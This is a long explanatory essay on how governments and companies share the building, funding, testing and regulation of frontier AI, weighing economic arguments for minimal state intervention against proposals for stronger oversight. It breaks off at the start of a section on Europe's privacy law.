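# Who Should Govern and Protect Advanced AI: Governments, Companies, and the Case for Minimal State Intervention

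## Who builds, governs and protects advanced AI today?

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, is general-purpose artificial intelligence that is among the most capable of its time. The term covers the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of private companies build these models. Governments build hardly any, but they make the law, run the intelligence services and command the armed forces. Governing advanced AI is largely a matter of how companies and governments share the work of building it and keeping it from doing harm.

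The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that states keep power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and AI firms themselves, while a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. On this account no single party is fully in charge, so it makes more sense to ask who does each of six tasks: building the models, paying for research, setting rules, testing the models, securing them, and answering for harm.

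### The six tasks

Companies replaced universities as the main builders of AI within about a decade. Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014. By 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. In 2025 industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models, according to Stanford's yearly AI Index, as quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

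Companies and their investors also pay for most of the work, by a margin that the spending figures below make plain.

Governments formally set the rules, but companies write much of the detail because the newest laws require each developer to publish and follow its own safety framework. This document describes the dangers the developer tests for and what it will do about them.

AI companies test their own models first. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, also evaluates models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how hard it has been to make outside testing compulsory. New York legislators included it in their first bill but removed it after fierce opposition, and California legislators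 added it in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text. Other countries are not clearly further along. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates 24 countries for readiness and finds that most are fairly well supplied with institutions but weak in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The ratings are based on public information, so they would miss testing that governments don't disclose.

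Security covers two different jobs. One is guarding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. The company holding the weights is responsible for this, and nearly every law and code that CSIS compared provides for it. The exception, which surprised CSIS, was a framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. The other job is protecting software, networks and essential services from attack. Everyone who runs them is responsible for this, with uneven help from governments.

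Liability for harm caused by AI still depends mostly on the older law of negligence, product liability and fraud. Illinois's new frontier AI law, for example, does not let injured people sue under it. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to freeze frontier development (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026). They allege that the companies cannot prevent catastrophic harm and are breaking California law (Associated Press, *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models*, 2026). Because the nonprofits are seeking a halt, even a win might not settle who pays when harm occurs.

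### Private and public money

The spending figures come mainly from Stanford HAI. The figure for capital spending, mostly on data centres and their chips, comes from *Follow the CAPEX* by the analyst Fitzgerald (2026), which adds up the figures four companies gave investors in October.

| Money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending forecast by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 | $720–740 billion |
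| Private investment in AI companies, world | 2025 | $344.7 billion |
| Private investment, United States | 2025 | $285.9 billion |
| Private investment, China | 2025 | $12.4 billion |
| Private investment, United Kingdom | 2025 | $5.9 billion |
| US public contracts and grants for AI | 2013–2024, total | $20.4 billion |
| European public contracts for AI | 2013–2024, total | $3.7 billion |
| Chinese state guidance funds, share going to AI firms | 2000–2023, total | $184 billion (estimate) |

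One year of private investment in the United States was 14 times what the US government committed over twelve years. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about ten times the government's twelve-year total.

These numbers do not measure the same thing. Capital spending pays for ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Private investment counts the money companies raised, however they spent it. Public contracts include purchases of finished products, and a count of them may miss secret programmes and the salaries of government scientists. Still, correcting for these differences seems unlikely to close such a large gap.

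China is the exception. Its guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn a return and serve state priorities, have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms. That is more than the $131.8 billion in private AI investment that Stanford HAI records for China from 2013 to 2025. The two figures cover different periods, but the private figures alone greatly understate China's spending on AI.

Private clusters hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity, so a government that wants to train a frontier model, or examine one closely, will often have to use a company's hardware. By 2025, Stanford HAI counted 85 AI supercomputers in China that were public or shared between state and firms, 44 in Europe and Central Asia (up from 3 in 2018) and 41 in North America. These counts don't account for the machines' size.

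### From general law to public ownership

There are roughly six ways to arrange all this, here in order of growing state control.

1. General law only. The state enforces property, contract, fraud, liability and criminal law, and writes nothing special for AI.
2. Self-regulation. Companies set rules and enforce them on themselves, alone or jointly. Twenty AI companies did so in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, and the Joint Commitment of September 2026 is a later case.
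3. Public-private partnership. Government and companies share a task, with or without a contract. CAISI's testing agreements belong here, as does the voluntary scheme for early government access to models in an executive order of June 2026.
4. Regulation with penalties. A legislature sets duties, and an official can fine a company that neglects them.
5. Licensing. A company needs permission before it acts, as a drug maker does before selling a new medicine. OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023.
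6. Public ownership. The state owns the laboratory, the computers or the company. Proposals of this kind often take CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as their model.

Supporters of minimal state intervention start from the first arrangement. They want the state to enforce general law and defend the country, and to add special rules only when a harm has been shown. They do not object to self-regulation, because companies choose it.

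These categories overlap in practice. A company may effectively need the government's consent even though no statute requires it, which is called de facto licensing. The step from self-regulation to regulation can also be small. CSIS found that the strictest state bills in the United States failed, and that the ones that passed mirror what the leading companies already did. In 2024 California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required a means of shutting a model down, and a year later he signed a far lighter bill. A developer that already publishes a safety framework has little to add under such a law, but it can now lose money if it breaks its own promises or misleads the public about them.

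### Some terms from economics

Arguments about which arrangement is best use a few economic ideas. An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. For example, a driver who joins a crowded road pays for fuel but doesn't compensate the people behind for the delay. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay, such as a street lamp. Towns buy street lamps because few people would buy one for themselves.

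Both can cause market failure, where voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than a feasible alternative would. Hidden information can too. If buyers of used cars cannot tell good ones from bad ones, they offer a low price for all of them, owners of good cars stop selling, and trades that would have benefited both sides never happen.

Government failure occurs when state action does worse than leaving the matter alone or using another institution. Suppose a town requires a permit for every garden shed and takes a year to issue one. Some residents go without a shed, others build in secret, and nobody is any safer. This is why the word "feasible" matters in the definition of market failure. A flaw in the market is a reason to intervene only if the available intervention would do better, given the officials and budgets that actually exist.

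Governments can fail through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. A taxi commission that hears mostly from taxi owners, for example, will tend to keep the number of permits low, so passengers wait longer. The conditions for capture are easy to find in AI. By Stanford HAI's count, industry's share of the AI witnesses at congressional hearings rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025, while academia's fell to 15%. According to Just Security, the largest companies call for regulation partly because they hope friendly rules will raise their competitors' costs. None of this proves capture, since legislators have good reason to consult the people who know the technology best.

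### Four ways of dividing the rule-making

| | Who makes the rules | What they ask of frontier developers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | States by statute; federal agencies by agreement and order | In three states: publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | No federal statute; the White House opposes the state laws |
| European Union | EU legislators; the European Commission supervises | Assess and reduce risks, disclose information | Duties in effect since August 2025 |
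| United Kingdom | Parliament and existing regulators | Nothing specific by statute; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | No frontier AI act |
| China | Central government agencies | Security assessment and filing for many public services; labels on AI-made content | Separate rules, no single AI act |

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating advanced AI by law. Its AI Act places the heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the Commission can add smaller models case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. American state laws start at ten times that amount of computing and focus on mass casualties and very large losses, while the European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's annual worldwide turnover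 or €15 million, whichever is higher, and under its timetable the Commission could begin imposing them in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice shows developers one way to comply, so companies keep some say over how they meet the rules.

Britain has relied more on expertise than on legislation. China regulates AI through separate measures, many of which concern content. In March 2025, for example, its agencies finalised rules requiring AI-generated material to be labelled.

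### American state laws and the attempt to override them

California passed the first of three American state laws on frontier AI in September 2025. New York followed in December, and Illinois's governor signed the third on July 6, 2026. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the main burden on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shows how closely they match. Each defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping its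 developer's or user's control.

A large developer in Illinois will have to publish its framework, file a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales, so the penalty probably matters less than the publicity. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, which checks whether the company complies with the law, a narrower question than whether the model is safe. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit requirements don't start until 2028.

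Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees something close to a national standard, because the laws share their definitions and the big developers operate in all three states. The second reading fits frontier models better. The first is more accurate for state AI law as a whole, where legislators have introduced hundreds of bills on many subjects and with differing aims. Montana, for example, passed a law in 2025 to protect the right to own and use computing power. Some free-market advocates also support mandated transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

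The sponsors of state AI safety laws think the laws are not enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues asked the companies to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development and have outsiders verify it. One reason they gave was that the technology would probably move faster than governments could.

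The federal government has been pulling the other way. In July 2025 the Senate threw out a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. On December 11, 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tries to get a similar result without Congress. The order does not itself override any state law, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) point out. It works by pressure:

- The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
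- The Commerce Department lists the laws it considers "onerous".
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, says when federal law displaces state rules that make a model alter "truthful outputs".
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard, though its authority over AI is doubtful.
- Agencies use federal grants as leverage, starting with broadband money.

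A year later, the results are thin. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 1, the FTC voted to seek comments on a statement that a federal scheme overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state law.

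The federal government has come closest to success in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 act, which covered discrimination by AI systems, not frontier models. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a milder law based on notices to the public. It is hard to tell from outside how much the lawsuits influenced that decision.

As of November 29, 2026, the federal override of state AI laws still rested on an order, a set of recommendations and a proposed agency statement rather than a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will take over the House in January, and sponsors of the leading House bill are rewriting it to preserve stronger state laws. State officials are now pressing for a federal law too. In September, a bipartisan group of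 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) reports.

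## What is the case for minimal state intervention?

Supporters of minimal state intervention doubt that Congress would regulate AI well, unlike the attorneys general who want it to. They make five independent arguments, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest. Three come from economists who wrote long before frontier models existed.

### Knowledge that no ministry has

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) noted that everyone in an economy makes plans, and that the dispute is over whether one authority or many separate people should make them. His answer depended on everyday knowledge of local circumstances. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle this week. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central authority, because whoever compiles them has to group together things that differ in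 place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

Prices let people adjust to changes without direction from a central office. If a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know why the price rose, and they don't need to. So the people on the spot should make the decisions if useful knowledge is scattered, changes quickly and mostly can't reach a central office, and if prices give each person the little they need to know from elsewhere.

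Competition also uncovers new knowledge. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls markets "a discovery process" in a 2026 essay on AI, and notes that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. A committee choosing national champions at that time would probably have missed them.

Hayek left room for an objection. He granted that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge available, although somebody has to choose the experts. Whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus is much closer to a scientific question than to knowing which steamer is half-empty. A few AI companies have most of the existing knowledge about that risk, their customers and neighbours have very little, and subscription prices don't reflect that knowledge.

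The reply is that the government still lacks the knowledge companies have, so officials who ordered changes to a model would be guessing. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep officials from designing models, but it is a poor reason to keep them from asking questions. *Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), estimates that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. Hayek was arguing against a single plan for a whole economy, and his argument does not easily extend to a reporting rule this limited.

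### Who wants the rules

Public choice theory assumes that voters, legislators and officials look after their own interests, much as shoppers and shopkeepers do. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) made the theory's best-known claim about regulation. It argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

Stigler's reasoning starts from the power to coerce, which the state has and even its most powerful citizens lack. An industry can use that power to get a subsidy, keep out new rivals, suppress substitutes (as butter makers would like to do with margarine), or have prices fixed. Cash subsidies are often the least attractive option because they draw in new firms that take a share. Stigler estimated that American oil import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5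 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner.

Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking firms fell for decades, even though the freight they carried grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for licences arrived each year. He also tested statistically what explained the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railway hauls were long and trucks therefore took little business from the railways. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks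 that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, to 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, traces Stigler's explanation of why the public puts up with this to the economist Mancur Olson. A few producers with a lot at stake can organise, lobby and pay for campaigns, while millions of consumers who each lose a few dollars cannot, and most never notice the loss.

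In AI, the main worry is licensing, which OpenAI once argued for. Requiring a licence to train large models would keep out the firms that might overtake today's leaders. Even ordinary compliance work favours large firms. Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at R Street and probably the most persistent advocate of light rules for AI, quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful" to a House subcommittee.

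Fifty years later, even Stigler's admirers think he went too far. One anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in his article, the first being that he "overclaims". ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that political distortions are everywhere, but holds that regulation is only sometimes worse than the problem it is meant to fix. The history of the airline board also fits his theory poorly. In the late 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter had appointed to the board, decided it was too captured to reform and worked with Congress to dismantle it. If the airlines had controlled their regulator as securely as Stigler's theory implies, they should have been able to keep it.

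A milder version of the argument survives these objections. The economist Sam Peltzman points out that rules can do some good on balance and still protect incumbents (reported in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and large firms bear the cost more easily than small ones. The American bank-safety rules of 2010 led many small banks to leave the business. The three state laws on frontier AI try to avoid this by putting the main burden on the largest developers.

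Stigler's theory also applies when an industry wants less regulation. An industry concentrated enough to win a licensing scheme is also concentrated enough to win an exemption, or a federal statute that overrides stricter state laws. The theory therefore gives people a reason to distrust whatever AI policy the AI companies ask for, which in some years will be no regulation.

### Real markets and real governments

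Even an ill-informed and half-captured agency might do better than an unregulated market if the market were bad enough. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1969 that economists can tell only by comparing real institutions with each other. He criticized what he called the nirvana approach, in which an economist finds that a real market falls short of an ideal and concludes that the government should step in.

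Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter from a Canadian free-market think tank, goes through the argument. Demsetz was answering Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate, who had argued in 1962 that private firms would invest too little in invention and that government or some other non-profit body should therefore pay for research. Demsetz found three fallacies in this:

- *The grass is always greener.* Arrow examined the market closely and gave the government only a few paragraphs at the end. The Fraser Institute compares this to a skating judge who watches the first skater and hands the prize to the second, unseen.
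- *The free lunch.* Arrow noted that inventors couldn't buy contracts to shift all their risks to other people. But setting up such contracts costs money, and if it costs more than they are worth, their absence is no waste. Miners leave some iron ore in the ground for the same reason.
- *People could be different.* Arrow blamed some of the shortfall on people's dislike of risk and on the carelessness that insurance encourages. Officials dislike risk as well. Demsetz thought that politicians held back improvements to the postal service because layoffs might cost them votes.

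A familiar argument about AI has the same structure as Arrow's. It holds that AI companies spend too little on safety because outsiders would bear much of the harm, so the government should set the standard. The premise may well be true, but the conclusion also depends on who would staff the agency, how fast it could act and who would pressure it. Winter and Bullock want a more capable state but acknowledge the limits of the present one. They note that private pay for AI experts can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and that in 2023 Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. They also note that Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart. One government may therefore be able to do a task that another can't, so comparing "the government" in general with "the market" is too coarse.

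Demsetz offered a method, and according to the Fraser Institute he had no dogmatic preference for markets. Writers who favour a minimal state can fail his test too. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, the legal scholar Cole (2013) accuses Demsetz himself of failing it in a famous paper on property rights, published two years before his attack on Arrow. Both sides could also draw on *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, which argues that how well an institution works depends less on whether it is a regulator, a court or a private body than on whether it is centralised and whether anyone can contest its decisions.

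There is often too little evidence about a new technology to make the comparison. Until there is enough, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case.

### Mistakes that can be undone

Thierer would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a new technology. Under this approach, which he calls permissionless innovation, people may build and sell new things without asking permission, and the law deals with harm when it happens. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, a 2023 R Street Institute paper, compares this to treating people as innocent until proven guilty. The opposite default is the precautionary principle, under which an inventor must first show that an invention is safe.

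The case rests on two mistakes a government can make, allowing something harmful and blocking something useful. Harmful products leave victims, who complain, sue and get the law changed. When a permit office blocks a useful product, the people who would have benefited never find out. Officials therefore get blamed for allowing harmful products but almost never for blocking useful ones, and rules that turn out badly tend to stay in force.

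Letting a new AI service start and stopping it if it proves harmful can cost much less than requiring a permit first. Suppose a service is worth $100 million a year to its users but has a one in ten chance of doing $200 million of damage a year. If the courts need two years to stop a harmful service, the expected damage from letting it start is one tenth of $400 million, or $40 million. If a permit takes two years, the expected loss from waiting is nine tenths of the $200 million that users would have gained, or $180 million.

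There are real cases of the second kind of mistake. Winter and Bullock, who don't share Thierer's conclusion, think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, through air pollution that cheap nuclear electricity would have prevented. They also cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. The hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. (Whether lighter rules raise innovation in general is a statistical question, and a few good stories don't answer it.)

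The figures are very different if the harm cannot be undone. If the one-in-ten danger were instead a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion loss in the first week, the expected damage would be $1 billion. The courts would act too late to reduce it, and the two-year permit would be well worth its cost, provided that the reviewers would have spotted the danger. Lawsuits also deter carelessness only up to the amount the company can pay. Winter and Bullock make the objection with a different nuclear example. The case against overregulating power stations has held up well, but almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons and wait to see who misused them.

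Supporters reply that the precautionary side can't rest its case on an enormous possible loss alone, as Winter and Bullock themselves concede. Restricting AI in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states, and a powerful AI system might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war as well as cause one. Supporters also argue that permissionless innovation was never unconditional. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* says that, in Thierer's view, experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat".

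Much depends on that exception and on who decides whether it applies. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, an earlier paper by Thierer, Castillo and Russell, recommended patience partly because AI was at a "nascent stage", a reason that has plainly weakened. By April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, many of them critical. Anthropic chose not to release the model to the public. Winter and Bullock observe that releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal. A supporter of minimal intervention can fairly answer that Anthropic held back without a law requiring it to. But the next company might not, and a court could do little about flaws that criminals had already used.

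### Many firms or one government

A person who dislikes one company's model can switch to another far more easily than they can switch governments, and governments can fine and imprison people. The fifth argument is that AI is becoming a main way for people to find and share information, so officials with a say over the models would also have some say over what people read. If a legislature grants powers for safety, later officials can use them for other ends. If all this holds, several competing companies are less dangerous than one political authority, even when the companies are no better than the politicians.

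In two American examples from R Street, officials found new uses for powers they already had, though neither case involved AI. Federal Communications Commission chairman Brendan Carr threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open.

Supporters apply the argument even to companies they don't like. After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models in June 2026, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to the escalation "even if you disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). In September, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer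 and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

This argument assumes that many companies compete, but few can afford to build frontier models. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz thought that a large market share earned through efficiency was harmless as long as the government let new competitors enter, and that federal and state governments usually created the monopolies that lasted. The law lets new companies enter AI, but the cost keeps most potential competitors out. Some new firms have entered anyway, so Demsetz's argument still has some force, though less than it had for airlines.

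The argument also depends on the state remaining stronger than any company. If one company had AI capable of threatening elections or armed forces, only a government could restrain that company, and the government would need to understand the AI to do so.

### What supporters still want from the state

The minimal intervention Thierer proposes in his testimony includes much more than general law and national defence. He wants Congress to override state rules on frontier models and to put CAISI (the federal testing office) and its parent agency in charge of frontier safety and security, with more authority and money if Congress sees fit. He would let Congress consider new transparency requirements or specially written liability rules if they pass a strict cost-benefit test. States would still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection.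 The Massachusetts attorney general's office said in 2024 that such laws already apply to AI. States would also decide how their own police and schools use it.

This is hard to reconcile with some of the arguments above. If competition reveals what works, fifty states trying different rules should be good. One federal office is also easier to capture than fifty state offices. Thierer answers that states don't really experiment separately in a national market, because companies follow the rules of the strictest large state, so California or New York ends up choosing for everyone. That is hard to dispute for frontier models, since developers release the same model everywhere, but it is less convincing for rules on how a local landlord or employer uses AI.

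### Letting companies lead is a different idea

People often include a second claim in the case for minimal state intervention, that AI companies should take the lead in making the rules. The clearest statement of this claim is Jade Leung's 2018 talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019). Leung argued that states are badly equipped to start governing AI, that private laboratories are better placed to do so, and that self-interest can push the laboratories in a good direction.

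The case for minimal state intervention rests partly on Hayek's point about knowledge. Companies have the expertise and see developments as they happen, while legislators write laws as if technology stood still. Companies also work across borders, which suits an international problem. Leung's argument about their motives assumed only that they care about profit. Badly made regulation costs them money, so they gain by fixing problems before legislators do. Customers and employees can also punish them, as had recently happened to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. And firms need a functioning world in which to sell their products. Her best precedent came from biotechnology, where companies that make DNA to order began screening their customers' orders voluntarily. Screening became US policy a couple of years after most of the American companies had started doing it.

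Leung wanted more governance of AI, beginning in the companies. Hayek and Stigler would have been uneasy with this. Hayek called handing planning over to organised industries monopoly, and remarked that few people like it when they see it. On Stigler's theory, leading firms that write the rules for their field together will eventually write some that keep others out. Leung's proposal should therefore worry people who want a small state because they trust competition, and its supporters may be happy with a large state later.

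Events have partly supported her view. Companies wrote their own safety frameworks first, and three states then made them compulsory, much as happened with DNA screening. But she also said that companies were not sufficient, since they cannot pass laws and others should check whether they keep their word. She said that some firms "really just don't" care and can get away with it. Winter and Bullock likewise argue that a group of companies might write better standards than any government could, but would still have no legal power over a firm that ignored them.

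### Preparing to regulate

In their own proposal, Winter and Bullock accept much of the case against early regulation, but they conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that a technology with such military uses will end up under some government oversight whatever anyone prefers. They also assume that building a competent agency takes years, so a government that waits for proof will start too late.

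Their list of measures is mostly about information and people:

- Developers report to a federal office and publish what is safe to publish, and auditors later check both.
- Employees who warn the government about serious dangers get legal protection, even if the company has broken no law.
- CAISI gets a firm legal basis, more money and a wider role in testing, and agencies get new ways to hire experts.
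- The government writes voluntary standards for protecting model weights and makes them a condition of grants and contracts.
- A regulator, not the statute, defines which models count, so that the definition can change.

Rules based on training cost can quickly become outdated. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind one of the best reasoning models of the time.

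Thierer could agree with a fair amount of this, and in practice the two positions differ most over timing. He wants Congress to override state laws promptly. Winter and Bullock would wait until a federal approach is ready to replace them, because Congress passes so little legislation that a broad ban on state rules could leave a regulatory gap for years.

The obvious objection to giving an agency new tools is that it will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this concern legitimate and rely on elected politicians to keep watch, but Stigler's work on regulatory capture gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. They do leave out wider emergency powers, partly because of how the Pentagon treated Anthropic in a contract dispute. They are less careful about spending. They would spend "an almost unlimited amount" and accept a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted, since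 the only economic harm that worries them is lost innovation. Demsetz would have asked where the staff would come from. People who can test a frontier model are scarce, and an engineer who joins the government leaves another job, perhaps a safety job at an AI company.

Still, the third assumption has held up well. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models came less than two months after the essay. Thierer saw the withdrawal as government overreach, but it also looks much like the improvised intervention that Winter and Bullock had said an unprepared government would make. It is hard to see how a smaller or less expert CAISI would have prevented it.

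### Defences outside the models

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that too much of the debate concerns how tightly to control the companies that build AI. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, habit and the pace at which organisations change. Many AI chief executives take AI's power seriously but ignore what slows its effects. The essay argues that some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main protection, do the same. Others treat today's institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit around them. Few people take both seriously, and that position is the missing quadrant of the title.

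They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making models behave as intended and keeping them out of the wrong hands can only be part of the defence. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, the most neglected part and want it to become central.

Much of the essay will appeal to supporters of a small state. Resilience does not require developers to get permission to train a model. The essay also criticises rules that protect existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Its main forecast is that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. This helps the argument for correcting mistakes afterwards, because slow effects give courts and legislators time to react. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet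 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. The forecast is much more plausible for medicine or law than for hacking, because an attacker with a capable model doesn't have to wait for any organisation to change.

Resilience also costs money, and those who pay for it often receive only part of the benefit. A hospital that secures its computers against attack pays the full cost, but it protects its own patients and gives some protection to every other hospital on the same network. A city that stockpiles protective equipment for a pandemic also slows the disease for its neighbours. These are ordinary examples of externalities and public goods, and even strict advocates of a small state usually accept government funding in some such cases.

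## Do lighter rules and less state direction lead to more innovation?

People who accept public money for pandemic supplies can still oppose a licence for AI models, because a government can spend heavily and regulate lightly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, notes that support for the national AI industry is now often presented in political debate as the alternative to regulating it. The effects of lighter rules and of less state direction therefore need separate evidence. Economists have found real costs from some rules, which helps the case for a small state, but they have also found real gains from some public spending.

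Good evidence on the effects of regulation or state funding is scarce, because nobody can observe the same economy with and without a policy. Researchers instead look for firms or places that escaped a law, or missed out on funding, for nearly accidental reasons. The studies below vary widely in how well they do this.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. This gives a firm with 49 employees a reason not to grow, and perhaps not to invent anything that would require it to hire.

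Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched tax records to patents for 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were more likely to hold patents, but the share of patenting firms dipped just below 50 employees and rose more slowly above that size. Firms near the threshold might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the economists also looked at how firms responded to changes in foreign demand. If Chinese buyers want more cars, for example, a French company that already exports cars to China gets a bigger market for reasons that have nothing to do with French labour law. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

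Aghion and colleagues fitted a model of how firms grow and invent to get from this dip to a national total. They estimated that the rules worked like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6% a year. About four-fifths of the loss came from affected firms inventing less, and the rest from fewer new firms and from firms being smaller. These estimates depend on the model far more than the dip does.

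The lost patents were nearly all for minor improvements. Among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most, the dip is barely visible, probably because a firm with 49 employees will take on the obligations that come with growing to 51 for a major invention but not for a minor one. Allowing for this lowers the estimated loss only slightly, to 5.3%, since minor improvements are useful too. The economists acknowledge that their estimate leaves out whatever French workers gain from the rules.

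This is the most careful of the studies on what rules cost, and the cost it found is real but modest.

### Apps after Europe's privacy law

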